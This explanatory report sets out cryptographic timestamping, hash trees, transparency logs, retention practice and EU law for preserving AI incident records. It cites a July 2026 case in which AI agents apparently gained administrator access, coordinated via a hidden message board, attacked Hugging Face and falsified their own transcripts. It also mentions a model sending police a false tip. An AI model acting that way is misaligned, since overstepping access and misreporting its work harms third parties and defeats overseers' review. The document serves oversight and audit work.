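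In June 2026, a software developer named Sahir showed that a tamper-evident log can still be backdated. In *Your tamper-evident log can still be backdated. Here's what closes that*, Sahir created a log of an AI session with every entry dated 1 January 2020 and ran it through the checking program of Sasana, an open-source auditing library. The program reported that the log was intact and had passed the checks of its hash chain, structure and completeness, but it did label the log "non-authoritative" because no outsider had confirmed the dates.

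Sahir's remedy is to send the hash of the session's opening entry to Freetsa, a free timestamping service in Germany. Freetsa returned a signed statement that the hash had arrived at 15:21:55 GMT on 18 June 2026. Sasana then put the statement into the opening entry and chained the later entries to it, so that nobody could replace the statement without breaking the chain.

This sets a latest possible date for the opening entry, but not for the later ones. The later entries depend on a statement that did not exist until 18 June, so they cannot be older than that, but the operator could discard them in August and write new ones after the same opening. To prevent this, the operator must also stamp the last entry, which depends on all the others. For a session that runs for days, stamping the log every hour or so would be sensible. Sahir's article suggests that any reconstruction would require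 a forged signature, but it overlooks the possibility of replacing the later entries.

The tool also continues without a stamp if it can't reach Freetsa, and marks that check as skipped. That is reasonable for software that people need to keep running, but if one session out of hundreds has no stamp, a reviewer should ask why.

### Signed tokens, linked certificates and newspapers

Freetsa is a timestamp authority, an organisation that signs statements about when hashes reached it. *RFC 3161* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) set the internet standard for requesting and issuing these statements. The company sends a hash, usually with a large random number so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result with its private key and returns it as a token. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The authority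 never sees the file, and the token does not identify the company that asked for it.

Reviewers who accept a token trust the authority's clock, its honesty and its ability to guard its signing key. Somebody who steals the key can sign a token with any date, so Adams and colleagues warn that a theft makes every token signed with it untrustworthy. If the authority kept a record of every token it issued, it may be able to tell real tokens from false ones. A company can also get tokens from two authorities, so a forger would have to corrupt both.

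*How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) proposes a linking scheme intended to remove the need for an honest authority. The service numbers its certificates, includes data from each certificate in the next, and tells each customer who made the next request. If the 3 July note is request 5,000 and a law firm makes request 5,001, the law firm's certificate contains the hash of the note, and a suspicious reviewer can ask to see the certificate. To insert a backdated note in August, the service would have to alter a certificate that the law firm has held since July.

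The service could still invent a series of customers long enough to exhaust anyone who checks. Real customers could also lose their certificates, so Haber and Stornetta offer a version that links each request to several later ones. They also describe a scheme in which the hash determines which other users must sign as witnesses. If a tenth of the users would lie and the hash selects 20 witnesses, a forger would need about $10^{20}$ attempts to find a hash that selects only liars. AI companies, universities and regulators could witness one another's records this way, although somebody would have to maintain the system.

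A simpler option is to print hashes in a newspaper. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta proposed combining a day's hashes into one and printing it in an advertisement, because libraries keep newspapers and nobody could alter all the copies. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020), the company Surety has used the 1991 paper's ideas since 1995, and photographs from 2018 show Haber with its latest hash in The New York Times. A reviewer who relies on the printed hash does not need to trust Surety about the date. However, a newspaper cannot show whether a hash existed at nine in the morning or at noon.

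### One hash for a thousand transcripts

On 3 July the company does not know that this note will matter, so it would probably miss the note if it stamped only the records that seemed important. Stamping every record at creation means the company does not have to guess which ones will matter.

Haber and Stornetta made this argument about businesses that handle many documents, a few of which later turn out to be incriminating. By the time a business learns which documents it would like to change, it is too late to change them. Haber and Stornetta called such documents "tamper-unpredictable", and the term fits most records of an AI incident well.

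Stamping each file separately would be tedious. Haber and Stornetta suggested listing the day's hashes and stamping the list, but a reviewer who wanted to check one file would then need the whole list. For the 1.2 million message-board entries in the Hugging Face case, the list would be 38.4 megabytes. A Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left, which reduces the data the reviewer needs to less than a kilobyte.

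The method is easy to follow with small numbers. Take four files and pretend that their hashes have only two digits:

- a transcript from agent A, with hash 12
- a transcript from agent B, with hash 45
- the 3 July note, with hash 80
- a monitoring alert, with hash 33

Combining two hashes means multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits.

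$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{the two transcripts:}\quad & 3\times12+7\times45=351 \;\rightarrow\; 51\\
\text{the note and the alert:}\quad & 3\times80+7\times33=471 \;\rightarrow\; 71\\
\text{the root:}\quad & 3\times51+7\times71=650 \;\rightarrow\; 50
\end{aligned}
$$

The company lodges only the root, 50. In August it gives the reviewers the note and two other numbers, 33 and 51, and tells them which side each belongs on. The reviewers hash the note and get 80. They combine 80 with 33 to get 71, then combine 51 with 71 to get 50, which matches the lodged root. This confirms that the note was one of the files used to compute the root, and the reviewers did not need to see the two transcripts or the alert.

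If someone had edited the note and its hash had changed to 81, the next two results would be 74 and 71, and 71 is not the root. With two-digit hashes, about one edited note in a hundred would still match the root by luck. Real trees use a function such as SHA-256, which makes the chance negligible.

The two extra numbers are an inclusion proof. Each level of the tree needs one hash, so a tree of $n$ files needs at most

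$$\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$$

hashes, where the brackets mean rounding up. Doubling the number of files adds only one. For the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the outside reviewers eventually saw at OpenAI, a proof would need 11 hashes, or 352 bytes at 32 bytes each. For the 1.2 million entries it would need 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. The company could have committed to either collection by lodging 32 bytes.

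Real systems also need to distinguish the hash of a file from the hash of a pair of hashes. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, does this by putting a different byte in front of the data in each case. Without this, someone could present two joined hashes from inside the tree as though they were a file.

### Records that keep growing

Agents can run for days, and their transcripts grow as they work. If a company hashes a transcript on Monday night and the agent continues on Tuesday, the finished file will not match Monday's hash. The company could save a separate copy each night, or it could treat every action as a separate entry in one growing tree and lodge a new root each night.

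The reviewers then need to know that Tuesday's tree contains everything in Monday's tree, unchanged and in the same order, which a consistency proof shows. Suppose the four files above were Monday's entries, with root 50, and the company adds four more on Tuesday that combine to 28. Tuesday's root is 3 × 50 + 7 × 28 = 346, or 46 keeping the last two digits. A reviewer who already has both roots needs only the number 28 to confirm that Monday's tree is the left half of Tuesday's. With a real hash function, the company could not supply a number that worked if it had removed one of Monday's entries.

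The proof is slightly longer when the earlier tree does not exactly fill one side of the later one. In an example from Laurie and colleagues, a log grows from three entries to seven and the proof takes four hashes. The maximum is one hash more than for an inclusion proof, so a log of 1.2 million entries would need no more than 22. A consistency proof protects only entries that reached the log, so the company can still leave a record out from the start.

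### Public logs and blockchains

RFC 9162 describes Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that browsers use to confirm a website's identity. If a certificate company issues a certificate to an impostor, the site's real owner can find it in the log. Anyone may submit a certificate, and the log's operator returns a signed timestamp. Observers can download the entries and request inclusion and consistency proofs. If the operator has signed a timestamp for a certificate but cannot prove that the certificate is in the log, observers have evidence of misconduct.

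These logs accept only certificates from recognised issuers, so an AI company could not put its hashes in them directly. But Laurie and colleagues note that the same design would work for any kind of data, and a log of hashes from AI companies would be fairly easy to build. Its main weakness would be that the operator could show one version to the reviewers and another to everyone else, and each version could pass every check. Observers can detect this by comparing the roots they have received, but RFC 9162 does not specify how, and it therefore treats each log as a trusted third party.

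A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together, in which each block of entries includes the hash of the previous block. The design draws heavily on the work of Haber and Stornetta, which the paper that introduced Bitcoin cites. To anchor a record, a company puts the record's hash, or the root of a hash tree that includes it, in a transaction. On a public blockchain such as Ethereum, reviewers have to trust that no group controls enough of the network to rewrite old blocks, while on a private one they have to trust the members that run it.

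*A Post-Quantum Evidence Layer for Incremental Migration of Legacy Digital Signature Systems* (Dilly and Martina) discusses a 2025 system that combines both approaches by recording the serial number and hash of each authority's token on a blockchain. The blockchain provides a second source of evidence, but a public blockchain charges fees and takes time to confirm each entry, and the reviewer must be able to query it later.

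| Where the company lodges the hash | What the reviewer has to trust | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamp authority | The authority's clock, key and honesty | A thief takes the key, or the authority helps to backdate a token |
| Linked certificates | Other customers are real and kept their certificates | The service invents a long series of customers |
| Newspaper | Surviving copies are genuine | The company loses the hashes that connect its file to the printed one |
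| Public log | The operator, or observers who compare roots | The operator shows people different versions |
| Public blockchain | Nobody can rewrite old blocks | One group gains control, or the ledger falls out of use |

For incident records, having two authorities in different countries timestamp a nightly root would probably be enough. The cost is small, and a dishonest company would have to corrupt both authorities. Publishing the root as well would let outsiders keep their own copies in case either authority closed.

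### The legal weight of a timestamp in Europe

Article 41 of eIDAS, the EU regulation on electronic identification and trust services, covers the legal effect of timestamps (consolidated text on EUR-Lex). A court may not refuse a timestamp as evidence solely because it is electronic or lacks "qualified" status. If the timestamp is qualified, the court must also presume that its date and time are accurate and that nobody has changed the data attached to it.

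Under this presumption, if the company produces the 3 July note with a qualified timestamp, an opponent who disputes the date needs evidence against it. With an ordinary timestamp, the company may have to call an expert to explain why the court should trust the authority that issued it. The presumption does not cover whether the engineer was right about the login details. UK law keeps the same presumption in its version of Article 41, *Legal effect of electronic time stamps*.

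A qualified timestamp must come from a provider that a national supervisor has approved, use an accurate time source and bind the date to the data in a way that reasonably rules out undetected changes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1929* (2025) lists the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. Providers that choose this route must support the RFC 3161 exchange over a secure web connection, scan for vulnerabilities every quarter and have testers try to break in every year. They may use only algorithms on an agreed European list.

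eIDAS treats ledgers differently. Under Article 45k, a court presumes that the records in a qualified electronic ledger are unaltered and in the correct order, but the article does not mention the accuracy of their dates. Qualified providers must also create and manage the ledger, so an open network such as Ethereum probably would not qualify. A company that expects to argue about a date in a European court would do better with a qualified timestamp, even if it also uses a blockchain.

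### How old proofs weaken

Haber and Stornetta pointed out that a break in a hash function casts doubt on every earlier timestamp that relied on it. Bank transfers are less fragile, because transfers already made still stand if somebody later breaks the method that protects them. In 1991, Haber and Stornetta thought Ronald Rivest's hash function MD4 seemed reasonably secure. Ten years later, RFC 3161 used MD5 and SHA-1 as examples. Researchers have since found collisions in all three.

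A collision attack helps someone who prepares two files with the same hash before lodging it. Replacing an existing record is much harder, because the forger has to make a new file that matches a hash already fixed. Broken signatures are a more serious problem for tokens, since anyone who can forge the authority's signature can make a new token with an old date.

An honest company can also lose a proof through the timestamp authority's poor administration. When an authority retires a signing key, it is supposed to publish the reason. Tokens from before the retirement remain valid if it does, but otherwise RFC 3161 requires users to treat every token signed with that key as invalid.

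A company can keep a proof valid as its methods age by renewing it while those methods are still sound. It gets a new timestamp, made with stronger methods, that must cover both the document and the old timestamp certificate. Haber and Stornetta first suggested stamping only the old certificate, but corrected this with Bayer in 1992. If the old hash function fails, the certificate might match two documents, and a new timestamp on the certificate alone would not show which was the original.

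Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *RFC 4998*, turned this into a standard for archives, some of which must keep signed records for 30 years or more. They describe two kinds of renewal:

- *Timestamp renewal* deals with a weak signature or an expiring key. The archive stamps the old timestamp again and does not need the original files.
- *Hash-tree renewal* deals with a weak hash function in the tree. The archive must hash all the original files again with a better function and stamp the result together with the old proofs.

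A company that has deleted its transcripts can no longer carry out hash-tree renewal for them. But it can delete one transcript for privacy reasons and still prove the dates of the others, because it needs only the deleted transcript's hash to keep the tree intact.

The largest renewal now under way is a response to quantum computers, which could eventually forge the RSA and elliptic-curve signatures that most authorities use. According to Identigate's *Post-Quantum eIDAS Signatures*, a company blog post from April 2026, most eIDAS signatures still relied on these methods. Identigate thought the algorithms and standards were ready but many providers were not. Later that year, Dilly and Martina could not find an outside authority that offered the quantum-resistant tokens they needed, so they issued their own on a laptop-class processor.

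Their results suggest that the new signatures are fast enough for timestamping. A token signed with the smallest version of ML-DSA, one of the new US standards, took a median of 3 milliseconds, compared with 29 for RSA. Its complete evidence record took up 23 kibibytes, compared with 10 for RSA. SLH-DSA, another US standard, took 147 to 437 milliseconds in the two versions they tested, and its records took up 94 to 265 kibibytes. Even the slowest version would be practical for a company that timestamps one root a night.

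ML-DSA depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, while SLH-DSA depends on hash functions. Dilly and Martina suggest that archives with high security needs could keep a token of each kind for the same root, so that if a breakthrough broke one, the other would still be secure. Because they ran the issuer themselves, their tokens show that the method works but are not independent evidence of the date.

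If a review finishes within a few months, the signatures on its timestamps will probably still be secure. Lawsuits over the same incident could take ten years, and renewing the timestamps only works if the company does it before someone can forge the old signatures. A root printed in a newspaper in July 2026 would avoid that risk because its date does not depend on a signature.

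## What does a timestamp proof leave unproved, and what can fill the gaps?

A timestamp proof tells the reviewers the latest date on which the 3 July note could have been written. They still have to find out whether the engineer was right, whether anyone wrote a conflicting note that evening, and what else the company has not shown them. A company can narrow these gaps by recording everything automatically, numbering the entries and giving outsiders a hash of the whole log on a fixed schedule. This costs very little for text. Even then, the log may contain false entries or lack information that was never recorded.

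### False entries

Anybody can timestamp a false statement. If the engineer misread a log on 3 July, the proof shows only that the misreading dates from 3 July or earlier. Reviewers have to judge a staff note against other records, which cryptography can't do for them. Machine records are more promising because the company can choose which machine writes them.

METR found that some agents in the July 2026 incident had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Prompt hashing would not have helped, since the hashes would have matched the falsified text. The company needs a recorder that neither the agents nor the project team can alter. One could run on the machine that executes the agents' commands, outside the agents' reach, and send a copy of each command to storage that another team controls. A second could copy the reasoning from the servers that run the model. If a transcript then showed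 a command that was missing from the recorder's copy, reviewers would have good reason to trust the copy over the transcript. Having a separate team administer the recorders, however, protects the records better from an embarrassed project leader than from the company's own management.

An intruder might also take over the machine that keeps the log. In 1997 the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee worked on a property they called forward integrity, which means that such an intruder cannot change earlier entries without detection. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes a way to achieve this with little computation. A journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, followed in 1999.

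The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere start with the same secret key. The logging machine uses the key to compute a check code for the first entry, replaces the key with a hash of itself, and erases the old key. It repeats this for every entry:

$$Z_j = \mathrm{MAC}_{A_j}(Y_j), \qquad A_{j+1} = H(A_j)$$

Here $A_j$ is the key for entry $j$, and $Y_j$ is a hash that depends on every entry up to and including $j$. $Z_j$ is the check code, which nobody can compute without the key. An intruder who arrives just after entry 500 finds key 501 but cannot compute key 500 from it, because nobody can run the hash function in reverse. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can recompute all the others and detect a change to any of the first 500 entries.

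Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that after the takeover, the intruder controls what the machine writes to the log. Cryptography also can't stop anyone from deleting the log, although the trusted machine will detect the loss the next time the two machines communicate. Their method ends each log with a closing entry that an intruder cannot forge at an earlier point, so a shortened log can be recognised. If a reliable, fast connection were always available, they would send every entry to the trusted machine immediately. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through computer networks in the 1980s, attached a printer to a network computer for much the same reason.

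AI companies usually have such a connection, so they should send entries away immediately and use the changing keys to protect entries during outages. At OpenAI, forward integrity could have protected the message board's log only until agents gained administrator access to Artifactory.

The larger problem for independent review is that whoever holds the first key can compute all the later ones and write a whole new log. If the company owns both machines, the method protects its records from agents and intruders but not from the company itself. An outsider would have to hold the first key, or receive hashes of the log as it grows.

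### Two notes for the same evening

Suppose that on 3 July a manager at the company writes in a second note that somebody has looked into the agents' requests for login details and found a harmless bug. The company hashes this note and the engineer's warning separately and gets a timestamp token for each.

When reviewers ask after the break-in what staff knew, the company can produce the engineer's warning to look vigilant, or the manager's note to suggest it had no reason for concern. Either note passes the timestamp check, and nothing in its token shows that the other exists. The timestamp authority may not be able to help reviewers find the other note, because RFC 3161 tokens do not identify the company that requested them.

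More notes make the problem worse. Ten yes-or-no questions about how a test will turn out have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible sets of answers. Getting all ten right in a single note would be impressive, but a company that lodged a note for every possible set would be certain to have a correct one, and a reviewer would learn nothing about the company's foresight from seeing it. A single Merkle root could cover all 1,024 notes, so the reviewer can't infer the number of notes from the number of roots.

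Reviewers therefore need to know how many notes there were, which a numbered log can show. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes one designed for a logger that nobody trusts, even at the start. Each entry receives the next number, and the logger signs and publishes a new commitment together with that number. If the last commitment on 3 July covers 4,180 entries and the engineer's note is number 4,117, the reviewers can ask to see the other entries from that evening. If the company logged the manager's note, it must be among them. The company can't remove it and renumber the rest without contradicting commitments it has already published.

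The company could instead keep two complete logs and show them to different people. To prevent this, Crosby and Wallach have anyone who receives a commitment pass it to auditors, who ask the logger for consistency proofs. If the two logs differ at entry 4,117, the company cannot prove that their commitments are consistent. This works only if at least one auditor is honest and every commitment has some chance of being audited. They write, "If the log is never examined, then tampering cannot be detected." This is a practical problem for incident records, because months may pass before anyone has a reason to examine them.

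Engineers call it equivocation when a log's operator gives different people conflicting evidence about the log's contents. SCITT, a design for public records of signed statements, is meant to address this problem, among others. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) sets out the design as an internet standard. A company signs a statement and submits it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its registration policy, adds it to a log that can only grow, and returns a signed receipt. The company may encrypt the statement, so the service doesn't have to be able to read it.

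Unlike with an ordinary timestamp, the company identifies itself, which is the important difference for the two notes. Anyone with access to the service can review every statement the company registered there. Statements about the same thing can also share a label, so a reviewer who looked up the overnight test run would find two statements from 3 July and could ask for both. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that transparency does not prevent dishonesty, but expect it to make dishonest companies accountable.

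A company could still register the second note with another service or under an unrelated label. The simplest answer is for the company and its likely reviewers to name one official log in advance, and for reviewers to disregard the date of any note from elsewhere. A private collection of alternative notes would then be useless to the company, and if it put both notes in the official log, reviewers would see both.

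### Files left out

If OpenAI had lodged a nightly list of commitments to every agent transcript, with a count, the outside reviewers could have checked the files they received against it on the first evening instead of estimating how much was missing. OpenAI's staff would also have seen sooner that their search had found only a minority of the transcripts.

A bare count would have been hard to interpret, because a large company runs many agents that have nothing to do with any one incident. Crosby and Wallach offer a better method, which labels each entry and records in each branch of the hash tree which labels occur below it. For example, a log might have six entries, of which only the third and sixth have the label "ExploitGym". The company gives the reviewers those two entries, one combined hash for the first two entries, and one hash each for the fourth and fifth. Each hash is marked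 to show that it covers no entries with that label. The reviewers compute the root from these five items and their marks. If anyone had changed a mark after the company lodged the root, the result would not match the lodged root. The reviewers can therefore confirm that they have every entry with the label, without seeing the other entries.

The method relies on whoever submits an entry to label it correctly. The name of the test, the model and the date would be easy to record automatically. But OpenAI's final selection also depended on whether a transcript mentioned the agents' message board, and nobody setting up the test would have thought to create a label for that. Reviewers would have had to get all the transcripts from the test and search them.

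They could also check a random sample of the numbered entries. If the company cannot produce a matching file for a fraction $f$ of them, a sample of $n$ will include at least one such entry with a probability of about

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

If 1% of the files are missing or altered, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If only one file in 100,000 is missing, the chance falls to 0.3%. Sampling is therefore a good test of whether a company's records are generally in order, but it is unlikely to find a single staff message that somebody wanted to hide. To find that message, reviewers should ask for every entry from the relevant team and dates.

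If the recorder stops working, there will be no entries to count, and the outage can look like a quiet night. The recorder should therefore write an entry every minute, even when nothing is happening, and include the previous entry's number. If the entries stop at 02:10 and resume at 05:30, reviewers know that they have no record of those three hours and twenty minutes, but they don't know why. Recorders crash and networks fail, and the incident itself may have caused the outage. Staff should log an explanation when they discover the gap, because an explanation written in August would be an assembled record.

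Sealing chat messages does not capture phone calls or corridor conversations. Staff who know that the company seals every message each night may also move their more awkward remarks elsewhere. The company should probably seal all its chat messages anyway, but reviewers should not assume that a complete chat log contains everything people said.

### Setting an earliest date

Including share prices in a record can establish its earliest possible date, because nobody can predict the prices. A randomness beacon, a public service that publishes a new random number at regular intervals, is a more convenient way to do this. NIST, the US standards agency, has run a prototype since 2013 that publishes 512 random bits every minute. If a file contains the number published at noon on 20 August, nobody could have made that exact file before then.

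The words in a file could be much older than the beacon number in it. A company that wanted its July warning to look like an August one could copy the text into a new file and add an August beacon number at the bottom. A beacon is therefore not much use for a staff note. The nightly commitments protect better, because the original note would still be in July's log, and reviewers who asked for all the team's July entries would find it.

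Beacons are more useful when the number affects the whole record. Suppose a company installs a new safeguard and reports that its agents then behaved well in a test, but reviewers suspect that the transcripts come from an earlier test. The company could have used a beacon's number to set the random choices that the model makes as it writes. Every later passage would then depend on the number, and a reviewer with access to the model could confirm this by rerunning a few passages. Exact reruns are often difficult on large systems, and they are impossible once the company has deactivated the model, as OpenAI did with its research model.

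A numbered log can also show when an entry joined it. Crosby and Wallach suggest publishing the log's latest commitment at the end of each round, for instance in a newspaper. If an entry comes after the last one covered by Monday's commitment but within Tuesday's, then

$$t_{\text{Monday's commitment}} < t_{\text{entry logged}} \le t_{\text{Tuesday's commitment}}$$

With hourly rounds, a reviewer can tell to within an hour when the company logged the note, but somebody may have written it earlier. If the recorder logs chat messages automatically as people send them, the two times should be nearly the same.

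The person who submitted the entry can keep the short proof and use it later without the company's cooperation. For the 3 July note, the engineer could show that the company had logged the warning even if managers later denied that it existed. Employees might have at least as much use for these systems as companies do, though reviewers tend to think of them as a way for companies to prove things to outsiders.

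### How far AI logging has got

Birkholz and colleagues published SCITT in June 2026 as a Proposed Standard, the first of the two levels on the internet standards track. It focuses on software supply chains, with statements about subjects such as security tests and software components, but the design can apply to other supply chains. A statement can hold almost any kind of data, so an AI company could register a nightly root as a statement about a model or a test run. The company and its reviewers would have to agree on how to identify the model or run.

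ISO/IEC 24970 is the standard aimed directly at AI logs. Its draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went out for a vote between November 2025 and February 2026. The draft recommends that entries about events have timestamps and that their order match the order of events where this is technically feasible. An organisation that uses timestamps must explain and justify their accuracy and precision. A company whose transcripts had no time for each action, as at OpenAI in July, would therefore have departed from a recommendation but not necessarily broken a requirement.

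Under the draft's general requirements, each organisation must identify its own needs for integrity and confidentiality. That is understandable in a standard meant to cover everything from cameras to chatbots. But an organisation will probably think first about protecting its log from intruders, while an incident reviewer also needs the log protected from tampering by the organisation itself.

*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June 2026. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, had reached public enquiry, and neither was finished. The British draft for comment, BSI's *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is dated 28 May. According to VDE, a German engineering association, the European draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is meant to support compliance with the EU AI Act, which sets legal duties to keep logs.

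Developers don't have to wait for these standards, as Sahir showed by adding timestamp tokens to Sasana. But the library's built-in check only confirms that the token contains the right hash. It does not check the authority's signature, so a forged token could pass. Checking the signature requires a separate program, OpenSSL, and the authority's published certificates. Reviewers should do this themselves and not rely on a report from the company's own tool.

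### What it would cost

Sealing a log takes little computation. Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype added 1,750 entries a second, signing a commitment for each, on a single core of an ordinary 2.4 GHz processor. Signing took 83% of the processor's time, so moving that work to other machines raised the rate to 10,500. They estimated that signing only one commitment in 16 would instead allow about 17,000. If 1,200 agents each took an action every ten seconds, they would produce 120 entries a second, about 7% of what the prototype could handle when signing every entry.

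Their proofs were also small. In a log of 80 million entries, proving that a randomly chosen entry belonged to the log would take an average of 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes, with a simple hash chain, but took about 3 kilobytes with the tree. The tree added 13.6 gigabytes to the 14-gigabyte log on the company's own disks. That is about 170 bytes an entry, which nearly doubles the size of a log of short system messages but would add only about 4% to a log of 4-kilobyte agent actions.

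Capturing and storing the records can cost far more than sealing them. The rough estimates below, for a test about the size of the one at OpenAI, assume transcripts of 20 megabytes, working environments of 10 gigabytes, a hashing speed of 500 megabytes a second and storage at two cents per gigabyte a month. None of these assumptions comes from OpenAI.

| Task | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hash all the transcripts once | 1,300 transcripts, 26 GB | 52 seconds on one processor core |
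| Keep hourly tokens from two authorities for a year | 17,520 tokens the size of Sahir's | 81 MB of storage |
| Store the transcripts | 26 GB | About 50 cents a month |
| Store hourly copies of every agent's working environment for five days | 1,200 environments, 1,440 TB | About $29,000 a month |

Storage systems that save only the changes between copies would greatly reduce the last figure. Even so, a company might reasonably seal every transcript and staff message but copy the working environments only once a day, or only when a monitoring alert goes off. It should record that choice in advance so that reviewers don't mistake a planned gap for a deletion.

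Staff time would probably be the largest expense. Engineers would have to connect the chat system, the bug tracker, the monitoring tools and the agents' servers to the recorder, and keep them connected when somebody rebuilds one. But waiting until after an incident can cost more. If OpenAI had used a few extra bytes to record the time of each agent's action as it happened, the outside reviewers would not have had to estimate the times.

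Companies will still want to delete old records, and they can do so while keeping the rest of the log useful. Crosby and Wallach simulated deleting everything except one server's entries from a log of four million. This removed 98% of the entries and 95% of the tree, and producing the smaller tree took 14 seconds. Auditors could use what remained to confirm that the company had deleted only entries the agreed rule allowed it to delete. But the company could no longer prove that commitments from the deleted stretches were consistent with later ones, so any audit that relied on those commitments had to happen before the deletion.

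## How long are the records kept, and who decides?

The company that ran the AI system usually decides how long to keep its records, often long before an incident and sometimes by accepting the default setting in a logging tool. Starting in December 2027, EU law will require some companies to keep certain logs for at least six months. In the United States, a company is largely free to choose until it expects a lawsuit. A short retention period can make a timestamp proof useless, because reviewers can't check a hash against a file that no longer exists.

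### How evidence disappears without bad intent

Many companies delete old logs automatically. A company that learns of an incident can suspend deletion, which lawyers call a legal hold, but this saves only the records not yet deleted. If the company deletes records after $R$ days and starts the hold on day $h$, the oldest surviving record dates from about day $h - R$.

OpenAI staff connected a monitoring alert to the attack on Hugging Face on 20 July 2026. If the company had a 30-day retention period, a hold starting that day would have saved the alert of 27 June, but not staff messages from late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. A 90-day period would have saved everything back to 21 April.

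Slow detection makes short retention periods more damaging. Anthropic took about two months to notice that its model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, so logs kept for 30 days would have expired before anyone looked for them. The first visa application that Hoefer describes dates from May, five months before Anthropic disclosed the applications.

Retention periods also differ from one log to another, as the law firm Troutman Pepper (2022) notes in advice on email break-ins and ransomware. Investigators may therefore find the connections an agent made but not the logins that preceded them. The firm adds that companies themselves can benefit from keeping logs, because they may have fewer people to notify if the logs show that an intruder reached only part of the data.

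Engineers can also destroy evidence when they repair a system. When OpenAI replaced its failing package store on 6 July, it erased the messages on the agents' old board, although it kept the old installation's storage. DZone's *AI Incident Response Runbook* advises that before any rollback, engineers save the state of the system, including the model, its instructions and the settings that control how random its output is. This is good advice, but an engineer trying to stop an attack may not follow it.

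Some security measures can also remove evidence. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, partly to prevent agents from coordinating without permission. If a company discards each agent's working environment when the task ends, the next agent can't find messages there, but an investigator can't find them either. The company would need to copy anything it wants to keep first.

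Withdrawing a model removes a different kind of evidence. Without the model, reviewers can't run it again with the same instructions to see whether it repeats the behaviour, and must infer from the transcripts why it acted as it did. OpenAI may still be able to restore its research model, which it encrypted after the incident. In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for as long as it exists, it will preserve the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every model it releases publicly.

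Other evidence is missing because nobody recorded it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without logs of prompts, tool calls, retrieved sources and plugin changes, it can be hard to prove what an AI system did or how somebody manipulated it.

### Zero data retention

Many companies run their agents on another company's model. The provider then has a second copy of the prompts and outputs, which the company using the model can't edit. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026) gives OpenAI's published default retention period for this kind of access as 30 days.

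Under a zero data retention contract, the provider does not store prompts and outputs after processing them. Robinson (2026) notes in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the exceptions vary by provider and service. A hospital or law firm may have good reason to want such a contract, since a provider can't leak or hand over text it never stored.

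The customer can still keep its own record. Darinor recommends building it in the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls, because the harness handles everything the model receives and every action before it happens. But the organisation under review makes and holds this record, which is the usual weakness for an outside reviewer.

A provider could keep a dated hash of each prompt and output without keeping the text. If the customer later handed over its own log, reviewers could check it against the provider's hashes. The contract would have to allow this, and the customer would need to add a secret random value to each text so that nobody could guess a short prompt from its hash.

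### When the hash outlives the file

Suppose a company lodges the hash of a transcript on 3 July and deletes the transcript in August. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text, and the reason is more basic than a shortage of computing power. A 20-megabyte transcript contains 160 million bits, while a SHA-256 hash contains 256. The number of possible files of that size for each possible hash is, on average,

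$$\frac{2^{160{,}000{,}000}}{2^{256}} = 2^{159{,}999{,}744}$$

Most of those files would be gibberish, but an enormous number would be plausible transcripts. In some, the agent would behave well, and in others it would steal login details.

A hash on its own doesn't prove that a transcript existed, because the company could have registered 32 random bytes and no outsider could have told the difference. With a numbered and labelled log, reviewers may be able to show that the company registered 1,300 transcripts from a particular test and can now produce only 900, but they still won't know what the other 400 contained.

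The hash becomes useful again if a copy turns up. An employee may have saved the file, or a backup may have survived the deletion, and reviewers can use the hash to confirm that the copy is exact without trusting whoever supplied it. For a very short record, though not for a transcript, a good memory might even be enough. There are far fewer plausible one-sentence notes than SHA-256 hashes, so if the engineer remembered the note of 3 July exactly, including the punctuation, and the company had hashed only the text, a matching hash would confirm the wording.

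A company that deletes files under a routine rule should log each deletion, with the date, the rule and the numbers of the entries affected. Reviewers could then tell a deletion that followed the normal schedule from one that happened the day after an alert.

### What European law requires

The EU AI Act's main logging rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or assess borrowers, and those built into the safety parts of regulated products.

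- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and oversee its operation.
- Article 18 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep its technical documentation, quality-management documents and declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market.
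- Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26 places the same six-month minimum on deployers, the organisations that use the system, for logs under their control.

The six-month rules apply unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. They also leave the company to decide which events are relevant. Article 12 gives a specific list only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. For that use, the log must include when each use started and ended, the database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

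These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even once they apply, they would probably not cover an incident like the one at OpenAI. The Act exempts most research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, and its list of high-risk uses does not include hacking tests inside an AI company.

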